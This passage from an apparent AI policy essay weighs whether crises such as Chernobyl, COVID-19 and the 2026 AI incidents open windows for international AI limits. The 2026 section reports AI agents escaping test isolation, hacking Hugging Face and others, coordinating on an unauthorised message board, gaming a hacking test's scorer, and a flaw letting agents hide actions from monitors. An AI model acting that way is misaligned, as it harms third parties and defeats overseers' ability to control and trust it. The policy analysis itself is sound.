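Earlier cases also influenced later ones. Three Mile Island led to guidelines that helped states negotiate the Chernobyl conventions quickly, and those conventions left less for a new treaty to cover after Fukushima. Counting Three Mile Island as a failure and Chernobyl as a success may therefore split one process into two separate cases.

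### When a crisis makes things worse

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, years before most American officials had expected it. That October, scientific advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission recommended against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to pledge not to build one, and argued that instruments could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge. But the Soviet success had made restraint look reckless, and in January 1950 President Harry Truman ordered the work to go ahead. By the end of 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen bombs. A pledge might well have failed, because Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb, but the shock of the 1949 test ensured that nobody tried to negotiate one.

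COVID-19 is the second case. Rich countries bought up vaccines for their own populations, and China and the United States blamed each other. Wilkinson and colleagues write that "vaccine nationalism and geopolitical blame games" prevailed over a clear common interest in controlling the disease. The United States has since withdrawn from WHO, which would have to run any new system.

An AI disaster could intensify competition between governments, as the Soviet nuclear test of 1949 did. An event that shows AI is dangerous also shows it is powerful, and a government may conclude that it must develop the technology before its rivals do. Some people who work on AI risk expect this, and also fear that clumsy regulation would turn AI researchers against safety as a subject. Secrecy is another likely response, as it was in the Soviet Union after Chernobyl. A company or government whose system caused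 the harm would have strong reasons to hide how it happened, and there would even be a reasonable argument for hiding it if the system had found a new way to attack computers.

Laws written quickly in a crisis can contain mistakes. Congress created a loan programme for small businesses in March 2020 and had to loosen its rules by June, after the businesses complained. A rushed AI law might limit large data centres but leave out small clusters. Lawmakers might be able to fix that mistake too, unless someone had already used the gap to train and release a dangerous model.

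### Waiting for a warning shot

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House, a British policy institute, argue that rapid progress on global AI governance may become feasible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. In their view, the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its industry, and China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights. They think a crisis might change these positions, but better summits will not.

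Wilkinson and colleagues draw their hopes mainly from the financial crisis of 2007–08. All the major economies suffered at once, experts broadly understood how the trouble spread, and central banks already had emergency powers. The Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules on bank capital followed. These are strong results, although Basel III is a set of standards that countries write into their own laws, not a treaty. Countries outside the main forums had rules imposed on them, and Wilkinson and colleagues give this as a reason for smaller states to prepare now.

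They recommend preparing before a crisis by drafting treaties that governments can adapt to the crisis that actually comes, agreeing on "red lines", and giving official AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies. Their example of a treaty prepared in advance is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs. The United States and others had a draft ready for years before it was politically possible to adopt it. But no disaster preceded Kigali, so it is better evidence that preparation helps than that crises do.

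Their criteria also make an AI crisis look unlikely to produce an agreement. They expect the least from crises with disputed origins, politicised experts and someone to blame, and an accident with an American or Chinese model could easily have all three. They see better prospects in a financial or infrastructure failure that hurts every major power equally, though governments might respond by regulating banks and power grids but not the training of new models.

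In 2023, *Risk Awareness Moments*, a blog post from the research group Rethink Priorities, proposed a broader concept: a point after which the relevant people are so worried about extreme AI risks that extreme measures become "possible, though not inevitable". A failed AI system could bring about such a moment, but so could a book, so the concept doesn't assume, as people usually do, that the change in opinion must come from a disaster. According to the post, it was checked less than the group's formal research. It gives no evidence about how often such moments occur.

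In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, Elmore (2025), who campaigns for a pause in AI development, calls it a fantasy that smaller disasters will bring "easy, free support" for AI safety. She is responding to colleagues who tell her they just have to hope for warning shots. Her criticism fits the historical cases, in which the people able to use a crisis had already spent years on the problem.

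Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise a different objection in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake first, so a visible disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system. People might then respond to that system's particular danger without doing anything about superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend acting on the warnings that already exist. The 2026 post *Warning shots* agrees that a fatal incident might come without a smaller one first, but argues that job losses, public statements and modest incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, could still build enough political will.

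The objection is strongest if AI goes quickly from weak to overwhelming. But *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that real systems are strong at some tasks and poor at others, and that progress may be slow enough for serious but survivable failures to occur. It also argues that ambiguous incidents are especially worth preparing for, which seems right because an unmistakable disaster would need less explaining.

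It is also unclear whether a series of small incidents would help. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which single events rarely opened a window, but experience accumulated over several events did. A reader commenting on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* raised the opposite pattern, which engineers call the normalization of deviance. People see a fault, nothing terrible follows, and they learn to live with it until several faults coincide. Which pattern occurs may depend on whether anyone investigates each incident and makes changes afterwards.

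### What a shock can't restore

A crisis can change what governments fear, what voters will accept and which officials get a hearing. In the coordination game described earlier, it can raise the benefit that governments see in an agreement or their confidence that others will join. But it can't recall a published model or make researchers forget a published method for training models more cheaply. Fear may even lead more people to copy a model before a ban takes effect.

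Governments faced a mild form of this problem with the ozone treaty. The most common CFCs last between 50 and 100 years in the air, and governments couldn't collect them once released. They could only stop adding more and wait for the existing CFCs to break down. Scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover by about the 2060s. Copies of an AI model don't decay in that way, and each one can produce more copies.

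An agreement to ban a weapon can work even when people still know how to make it. Chemists still know how to make nerve gas, yet the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. Making the gas in quantity takes particular chemicals and equipment that inspectors can look for. A crisis could likewise restore limits on AI as long as dangerous systems still needed something scarce and visible, which at present means large numbers of chips. A crisis could make governments willing to count those chips, but if the chips were no longer scarce, it would not make them scarce again.

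The time an agreement takes therefore matters much more than it did for ozone. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips when the crisis strikes, and the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year. An agreement as quick as the Chernobyl conventions would arrive when training took about 63,000 chips. After 28 months, the time from the report of the ozone hole to the Montreal Protocol, training would take about 7,700. After about seven years and five months, the time from the first COVID-19 cases to the May 2027 target for the pandemic annex, it would take 29. Scher and colleagues think clusters that small may be quite difficult to find.

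A crisis might also make governments willing to act when it is already too late. If terrorists used a stolen or published model to cause a disaster, governments would want to restrict such models, but they could no longer restrict that one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on warning signs of losing control of AI sorts them by severity. At level 3, several signals may be converging, but people can still correct course. At level 4, that ability may start to break down, real harm may have occurred, and the system may be actively concealing what it does. Since Birkland's focusing events usually require visible harm, the evidence most likely to persuade governments to act could appear just as their options begin to disappear.

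## Did the AI incidents of 2026 reopen the window?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. The largest training runs still needed large, visible data centres at the time, so by Barnett's test the coordination window was still open, but governments lacked the will to use it. By the start of December, the attack and the incidents after it had led to a lot of talk and several voluntary commitments. But Congress had passed no limit on frontier AI, and the United States and China had published no agreement to set one.

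### The attack and what it damaged

OpenAI was internally testing how well several of its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls isolating them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this.

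*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents coordinated the hack over several days through an unauthorised message board. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated test environment, used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had found a general way to cheat at the hacking test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheating.

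The three investigators spent a total of only six days at OpenAI studying 1,200 agents. They state that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The reported damage was to computer systems at Hugging Face and elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents got into other outside companies' environments, and that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their tests. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. As far as these accounts show, the agents still depended on OpenAI's computers, so they were far from the self-sustaining population discussed earlier.

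In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) argues that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. If that is right, the weak point was the laboratory, where developers run their most capable models first and sometimes with fewer safeguards. Rules that apply only once a company sells a model would not have covered the incident.

Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed breaches too. A summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), refers to a "wave of autonomous cybersecurity breaches", of which the July attack was the most notable. Because four companies were involved, it is harder to blame the breaches on one careless laboratory.

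### Who did what, and whether it binds anyone

| Date in 2026 | Response | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| July | Employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier" | Talk |
| 23 July | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Talk, unless Congress passes it |
| August | OpenAI pauses frontier training | Voluntary commitment |
| September | Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Talk |
| September | UN Security Council briefing | Talk |
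| September | OpenAI pauses training again, for 11 days | Voluntary commitment |
| 25 September | United States and China announce a dialogue and an incident channel | Talk |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary commitment |
| November | Voters pass more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres | Binding rule, locally |
| 16 November | US Commerce Department tightens limits on China's access to AI chips | Binding rule |
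| 19 November | Trump and Xi agree that humans must be involved in military decisions | Talk |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks to its next model | Voluntary commitment |

The binding rules concern buildings and exports. None of them limits what a company may train or requires it to keep its agents contained.

### The companies' pauses

Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

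OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood reported more weaknesses on 22 October, from a review earlier in the year. One of these weaknesses could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring systems. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. If invited evaluators can't yet confirm repairs at a company that wants their approval, American and Chinese inspectors would have a much harder job in each other's data centres.

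Anthropic's delay is longer. Its chief executive, Amodei, had argued in his September essay for slowing AI enough for safety work to keep up. On 30 November he announced the delay and a set of legislative proposals, listed in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and the government could block models that failed independent tests. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. That wait would limit them to four to six generations a year even if each successor took no time to build, so it would probably do more to prevent a sudden acceleration than to slow development at an ordinary pace.

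Amodei still called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. His own six-week delay shows the limits of acting alone. It was nearly a quarter of the six months that Scher and colleagues thought an American pause might gain before a Chinese company caught up. A company can delay that long once, perhaps twice, before it has to worry about losing its lead.

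### The White House accord

On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page agreement at the White House. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts describe its four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and set up a board committee to review the audits and make sure problems get fixed.

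These precautions are sensible, and the first layer is supposed to prevent attacks like the one in July. But there is no formal way to enforce the precautions. President Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

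The accord may even have been a step back. In June, before the attack, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring said the White House "apparently went in the other direction" in September, when it endorsed what the president described as self-policing. The two policies could coexist, but the newer one leaves more of the checking to the companies.

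Outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies have kept their promises. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general). After its first meeting in October, he said it had agreed on a "protocol and path" for carrying out the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). That plan does not show that any company has hired an auditor yet. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in stricter requirements, but her question is fair.

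Federal agencies can also use existing laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating several leading AI companies and can compel executives to testify. It could punish a company for misleading customers about safety, but it has no power to limit training.

### Congress before and after the election

Congress had less time than the companies. In mid-September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) judged that the chance to pass anything before the November elections was essentially gone. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their bill. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) found no consensus and noted that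 Trump opposed regulation.

The bill most closely tied to the July attack would probably not have applied to it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. The July attack began in a test with a model that OpenAI had not released.

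Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, fits the attack better. It would require incident reports and independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill grew out of a draft from June, which is consistent with Kingdon's view that solutions usually exist before the problem that gets them noticed. Its two main sponsors have since begun to disagree over whether states may keep stricter rules.

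Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A law on frontier AI will therefore need Republican votes, and many more if Trump opposes it. Some Republicans are already interested. In November, members of both parties set up a House caucus on AI safety that will help investigate incidents and advise Congress on how to respond.

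### What came of the talks with China

On 25 September, after Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' wording, which is nearly identical, though the Chinese version puts the next exchange "in November" and the American one "by November". "Next" implies that officials had already held at least one exchange, so the summer's incidents may have sped up an existing conversation rather than started it.

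The response closely parallels that of 1963, when the first result of the Cuban missile crisis was also an emergency line. That line took eight months to agree, whereas Washington and Beijing announced theirs about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. But on 11 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still describing it as something the two governments were setting up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. That would help prepare for verification, because inspectors from two countries can't enforce a limit on dangerous models if they disagree about how to test for danger.

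Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that Bessent had said the two sides would take the dialogue forward in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

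So the two governments did talk about AI in November. It is unclear whether the presidents' conversation was the promised exchange or whether officials also held a separate session. Neither government seems to have publicised one. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the military understanding did not appear in any written statement. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI but that neither side announced a major breakthrough.

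The understanding on military decisions is worth having, but it would not have prevented the July attack, which involved no military. It also has no means of verification, and an outsider can't see whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments set clear limits beforehand.

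Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese developers rent in data centres abroad. China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent calling the two issues separate and reports his view that keeping the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

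These chip rules stem more from a spy scandal than from rogue AI agents. In October *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence believed a Chinese agent had a close relationship with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and Congress began asking how restricted chips had been reaching China. The rules could help or hinder a future restraint regime. Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are, which would also be necessary under the MIRI draft. But Bessent also said that China is trying to build its own chip industry. Chips are easy to track now because only a few factories make them. If the restrictions speed up China's efforts, production will spread beyond those factories, which is one of Barnett's fifteen pathways.

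### Did the public change its mind?

Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before the summer's incidents. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% thought AI was advancing "too quickly", 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were not sure. After the incidents, Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

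The figures are almost the same, but the questions differ. AP-NORC's answers add up to 99%, so it recorded hardly anyone as unsure. If Pew's undecided respondents had all chosen "about right" or "too slow" when pressed, its result would look like AP-NORC's. If most of them had chosen "too quickly", concern may have fallen. The safest conclusion is that the incidents did not cause a large jump in concern.

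YouGov (2026) found little difference between the parties at the end of May, when 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the later AP-NORC poll, the figures were about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans. The wider gap could come from different question wording, or Republicans may have moved towards the president's position. If the pace of AI becomes a partisan question, a law will be harder to pass, no matter how many people are worried.

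Concern that the government was doing too little to regulate AI was rising before July. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked people in April 2025 and again in March 2026 whether the government was "doing enough to regulate the use of AI", and the share answering no rose from 69% to 74%. Repeating that question now would help separate the effect of the incidents from the existing trend. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked one set of questions in February and March and repeated it in June and July, but OpenAI did not disclose the attack until 21 July, too late for the second round to capture much of the reaction.

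AI may have come to matter more to voters during 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey from the turn of June in which 27% of registered voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. In November, 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The 6% and 56% aren't directly comparable, because people call an issue major much more readily than they rank it above the economy or health care, and because the exit poll also asked about data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity bills. Even so, an issue that so few people ranked highly in June is unlikely to have mattered this much in November without some real increase in attention.

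People can pay more attention to AI without supporting a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a mid-September survey in which most respondents worried that AI models would harm people on their own initiative, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. Respondents wanted AI to slow down, but they also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. A president could use those answers to justify a waiting period, an arms race or a treaty with China.

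### The five conditions

Of the seven crises in the previous section, Fukushima is the closest match on the five conditions that help a crisis produce an agreement.

| Condition | Fukushima, 2011 | AI incidents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Yes | No |
| Clear cause | Yes | Mostly |
| Cross-border harm | Little | Unclear |
| Ready solution | Partly | Partly |
| Aligned politics | No | No |

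The cause is clearer than many people expected for an AI accident, because the company published an account and gave outsiders access. Nobody has had to ask which government was responsible. The harm is less clear, because the public does not know how many of the organisations OpenAI warned are outside the United States. Bills and the MIRI draft offer solutions, but no government has adopted the draft as its position. No international body has the authority over AI that the IAEA has over nuclear safety, though the new dialogue could grow to fill a small part of that role.

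Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi both favour human control in general terms, but that may not lead to binding rules. After Fukushima, governments that favoured safe reactors still settled for a non-binding declaration. An agreement to share test methods and report accidents therefore looks more likely than one that restricts training.

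### Fast revival or brief alarm

The case for optimism is that people who had seemed unwilling to change their positions did so within five months. The leading AI company stopped training twice, the head of another asked for legal limits on his own industry, and the two rival governments agreed to warn each other of accidents. On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published a warning against handing society over to AI. Members of Congress now openly propose banning superintelligence, which few people would have expected at the start of the year. All this followed an attack that did far less harm than Chernobyl or COVID-19, so a worse incident might lead to much bigger changes.

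Almost everything on that list can be undone by whoever did it. OpenAI decided when its pauses began and ended, and the second lasted less than two weeks. The signatories of the accord can ignore it without breaking any law. Trump has resisted slowing down because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and his government tightened chip controls while talking about cooperation. If no serious incident occurs for a year, the companies will have less reason to hold back, and public attention may move on, as in the cycle Downs described.

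The pessimistic account better fits what the two governments have done so far, but the optimistic one better fits what voters, legislators and some executives now say they want. The incidents opened a policy window in the United States, mainly for domestic rules on testing, reporting and shutdown. There is much less sign of a window for international limits, which would need a similar opening in Beijing. A domestic law could still help bring about such limits, because a government that can inspect its own laboratories has something to offer a rival in exchange for inspections.

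One of the outside investigators, writing a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack a "major warning shot" that might be the last. Smaller incidents followed within weeks, so it was not literally the last warning. But the agents in July left a record that outsiders could read afterwards. More capable agents might hide their tracks, and a later incident could then do more damage while people learn less from it.

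### What the coming months will show

It is too early to count the lack of a treaty as a failure. At the speed of the Chernobyl conventions, a text would have been ready in mid-December 2026, but at the speed of the Montreal Protocol it would take until November 2028. In both cases, however, governments had been working on the subject before the crisis. Neither Washington nor Beijing has published anything to suggest that it is drafting limits on training.

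Several things should become clearer before then. Clayton's task force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the federal role in regulating it, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027. The new Congress meets in January, and its first months will show whether Republicans keep supporting the bills they sponsored in the summer. Trump and Xi may meet again at the December G20 summit in Miami, where the dispute over chips could either crowd out the dialogue or give both a reason to continue it.

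The incident channel will be the hardest part for outsiders to judge. If an American company's AI agents got into a Chinese network and Washington warned Beijing in time, neither government would have much reason to announce it.

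## How urgent is action if nobody knows how the window will close?

A simple calculation shows that the risk of sudden closure doesn't necessarily make action more urgent than gradual closure does. The numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning and aren't estimates about AI.

Suppose an attempt to agree on limits would have a 0.30 chance of success today. If the window has a 20% chance of closing permanently each year, but an attempt remains just as likely to succeed while it is open, the chance that it is still open after two years is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The chance of success is then 0.64 × 0.30, or about 0.19. If the window never closes but the chance of success falls by a fifth each year, it drops from 0.30 to 0.24 and then to about 0.19. Waiting two years therefore reduces the chance of success by the same amount in both cases.

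Waiting could still be the better choice if governments used the two years to build trust or improve inspection tools. But they would have to raise the chance of success, given an open window, above 0.30/0.64, or 0.47. That threshold depends heavily on the yearly loss.

| Yearly loss | Chance of success after waiting two years | Chance, given an open window, above which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|
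| 5% | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| 20% | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 40% | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.08 | Waiting never pays |

The possibility that a crisis will reopen the window makes little difference over two years. If a shut window has a 10% chance of reopening each year, the chance of success at the end of the two years rises from 0.192 to 0.198. Even if every shut window reopened a year later, the chance of success would reach only 0.25. Over ten years, a 10% chance of reopening matters more. It raises the chance of success from 0.03 to 0.11, but that is still only about a third of the chance governments had at the start.

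The two cases do differ in what governments would see. If the window shuts suddenly, governments that wait two years have a 64% chance of finding it still fully open, and may then conclude that waiting does no harm. Even after five years, the chance is about a third. Someone could at least measure a gradual decline, though people may not look for one.

How urgent it is to act depends on how fast the chance of success falls, what governments would learn by waiting, and whether they would notice the decline and could reverse it. Knowing whether the window closes suddenly or gradually is therefore not enough to judge the urgency.

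### What waiting can teach

In economics, the OECD explains, quasi-option value is the value of the information a decision maker gains by delaying a step that can't be undone. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In their example, people who leave a wilderness alone this year can still develop it next year, but they can't restore it once they develop it. If they might later learn how valuable the wilderness is, leaving it alone for now is worth more than a calculation that ignores learning would suggest. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict such irreversible activities to some extent.

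The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose publication brings a benefit of 10 if the model is safe and a loss of 30 if it is dangerous. If there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, publishing today is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2, so a developer who had to decide today should publish. Now suppose that a year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, and that the delay would reduce the benefit of a safe model from 10 to 8. The developer would publish only a safe model, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 8, or 6.4. Publishing after a year without testing would be worth 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 30, or 0.4. The quasi-option value is the difference between 6.4 and 0.4, or 6.0.

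Waiting helps only if the tests are reasonably good, because its benefit comes from what people learn from them. If the tests caught only a quarter of dangerous models, waiting would be worth 1.9, slightly less than publishing at once.

For governments, this is an argument for early limits, because limits postpone the irreversible act of training or releasing a dangerous model. But opponents can argue that early limits may also do irreversible harm. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be as irreversible as the harm it prevents, since money spent on equipment with only one use can't be recovered. Limits could also delay a useful treatment, and patients could die waiting for it. Bad rules may also be hard to change. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each veto changes to the limits, so either could keep a badly chosen limit in place. An agency with power over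 the world's chips might resist giving up that power.

In *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, Pommeret and Prieur explain that irreversible environmental damage favours acting sooner, while irreversible policy costs favour acting later. Studies of climate policy disagree about which effect is stronger. *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* found that the risk of irreversible damage usually dominated. In *Option Values and Global Warming Irreversibilities*, Parry (1992) found that the possibility of learning could justify either more or less action, and would probably favour more only in extreme scenarios. Saphores and Carr found no simple answer when uncertainty is small, but concluded that governments should cut pollution immediately when uncertainty is large enough.

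AI looks more like the extreme scenarios than the mild ones, because a single model could do great damage and nobody can recall its weights once they are released. Governments can usually repeal a rule, even if they do it late. This difference favours early limits over early releases, but it also favours limits that expire unless governments renew them. Expiry dates are risky too, because an agreement could lapse during a quarrel and be much harder to restart.

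### Cooperation when the threshold is uncertain

Quasi-option value concerns a single decision maker, but governments would have to restrain AI together. Uncertainty about where the danger begins could make that much harder. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this with 500 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten.

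Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Each chip anyone bought earned every member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. The players first proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, neither of which was binding. They then bought their chips in a single round.

Ten of the groups knew the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 per player. The other 40 knew only a range centred on 150, from which the computer would draw the threshold after everyone had bought. In every group, all ten players would have been better off if the group had bought enough chips to be safe.

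The theory predicts that cooperation will break down abruptly as the range widens. Suppose a group is about to buy enough chips to reach the top of its range, and one player considers leaving out an expensive chip. She would save €1 and lose €0.05 in earnings, a net gain of €0.95, but a catastrophe would cost her €15. If the range is 10 chips wide, leaving out the chip raises the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of €1.50, so she should buy it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chance rises by only 5 points, an expected loss of €0.75, so she should leave it out. Everyone else faces the same choice, so cooperation breaks down. The gain equals the expected loss at a width of 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

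| Threshold | Width of range | Groups out of ten sure to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 | 18% |

The results fit the prediction well. The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30% chance of escaping catastrophe. In the last three rows, only one of the 30 groups had any chance of escaping, and its chance was 7%. Pledges also became less reliable as the range widened.

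In an earlier experiment, published in 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty about how much players would lose did not affect cooperation, while uncertainty about the threshold made cooperation collapse. Mengesha applies this research to AI in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but writes that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of the threshold are uncertain. The claim about consequences doesn't match Barrett and Dannenberg's result. Their result suggests that governments may not need to settle whether an AI disaster would kill thousands or billions before they cooperate, but that not knowing what would set it off could stop them.

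The players in these experiments chose only once, and what they knew never changed. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) examines what happens when better information arrives later. In its experiment, 240 people played in 40 groups of six, and each person started with $40. Over ten rounds, players could pay up to $4 a round into their group's common fund. If the fund ended below the threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of the money they had left.

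Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120. The other 30 knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. In the sixth round, ten of those 30 received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, and another ten received one that narrowed it to between $108 and $132. Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold paid in at least $120, as did seven of the ten that received the precise warning, four of the ten that received the vague one, and three of the ten that received none.

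The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with so few groups, the difference between seven and three could be due to chance. Only two of the groups with the precise warning reached $132, or $22 a player, the amount needed to be completely safe. So good information can help even halfway through, but it has to be very precise, and people may still contribute slightly too little. Barrett and Dannenberg add that real warnings may be wrong or arrive when little can be done.

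### Agreeing on red lines

A red line, in AI policy, is a limit that governments agree no developer or AI system may cross. If a red line has to mark the point where AI becomes catastrophically dangerous, the experiments are discouraging. Players failed to cooperate when the threshold could be about 7% above or below its average, and estimates of algorithmic progress differ so widely that nobody can locate a dangerous level of training compute that precisely. The players also knew the odds. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that some studies find groups do even worse when the odds are unknown, though others find no clear difference.

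But governments can choose exactly where to draw a red line, and it doesn't have to be where the danger begins. The MIRI draft does this with its ceiling on training compute. Everyone would know whether a training run was above the ceiling, even if nobody knew whether the run was dangerous.

A line chosen this way needs a penalty, because nothing terrible automatically happens to a state that goes slightly over it. Barrett and Dannenberg likewise argue that when fear of a climate threshold is too weak to deter anyone, countries need a penalty such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. A declaration of red lines without inspections and sanctions would give states little reason to comply.

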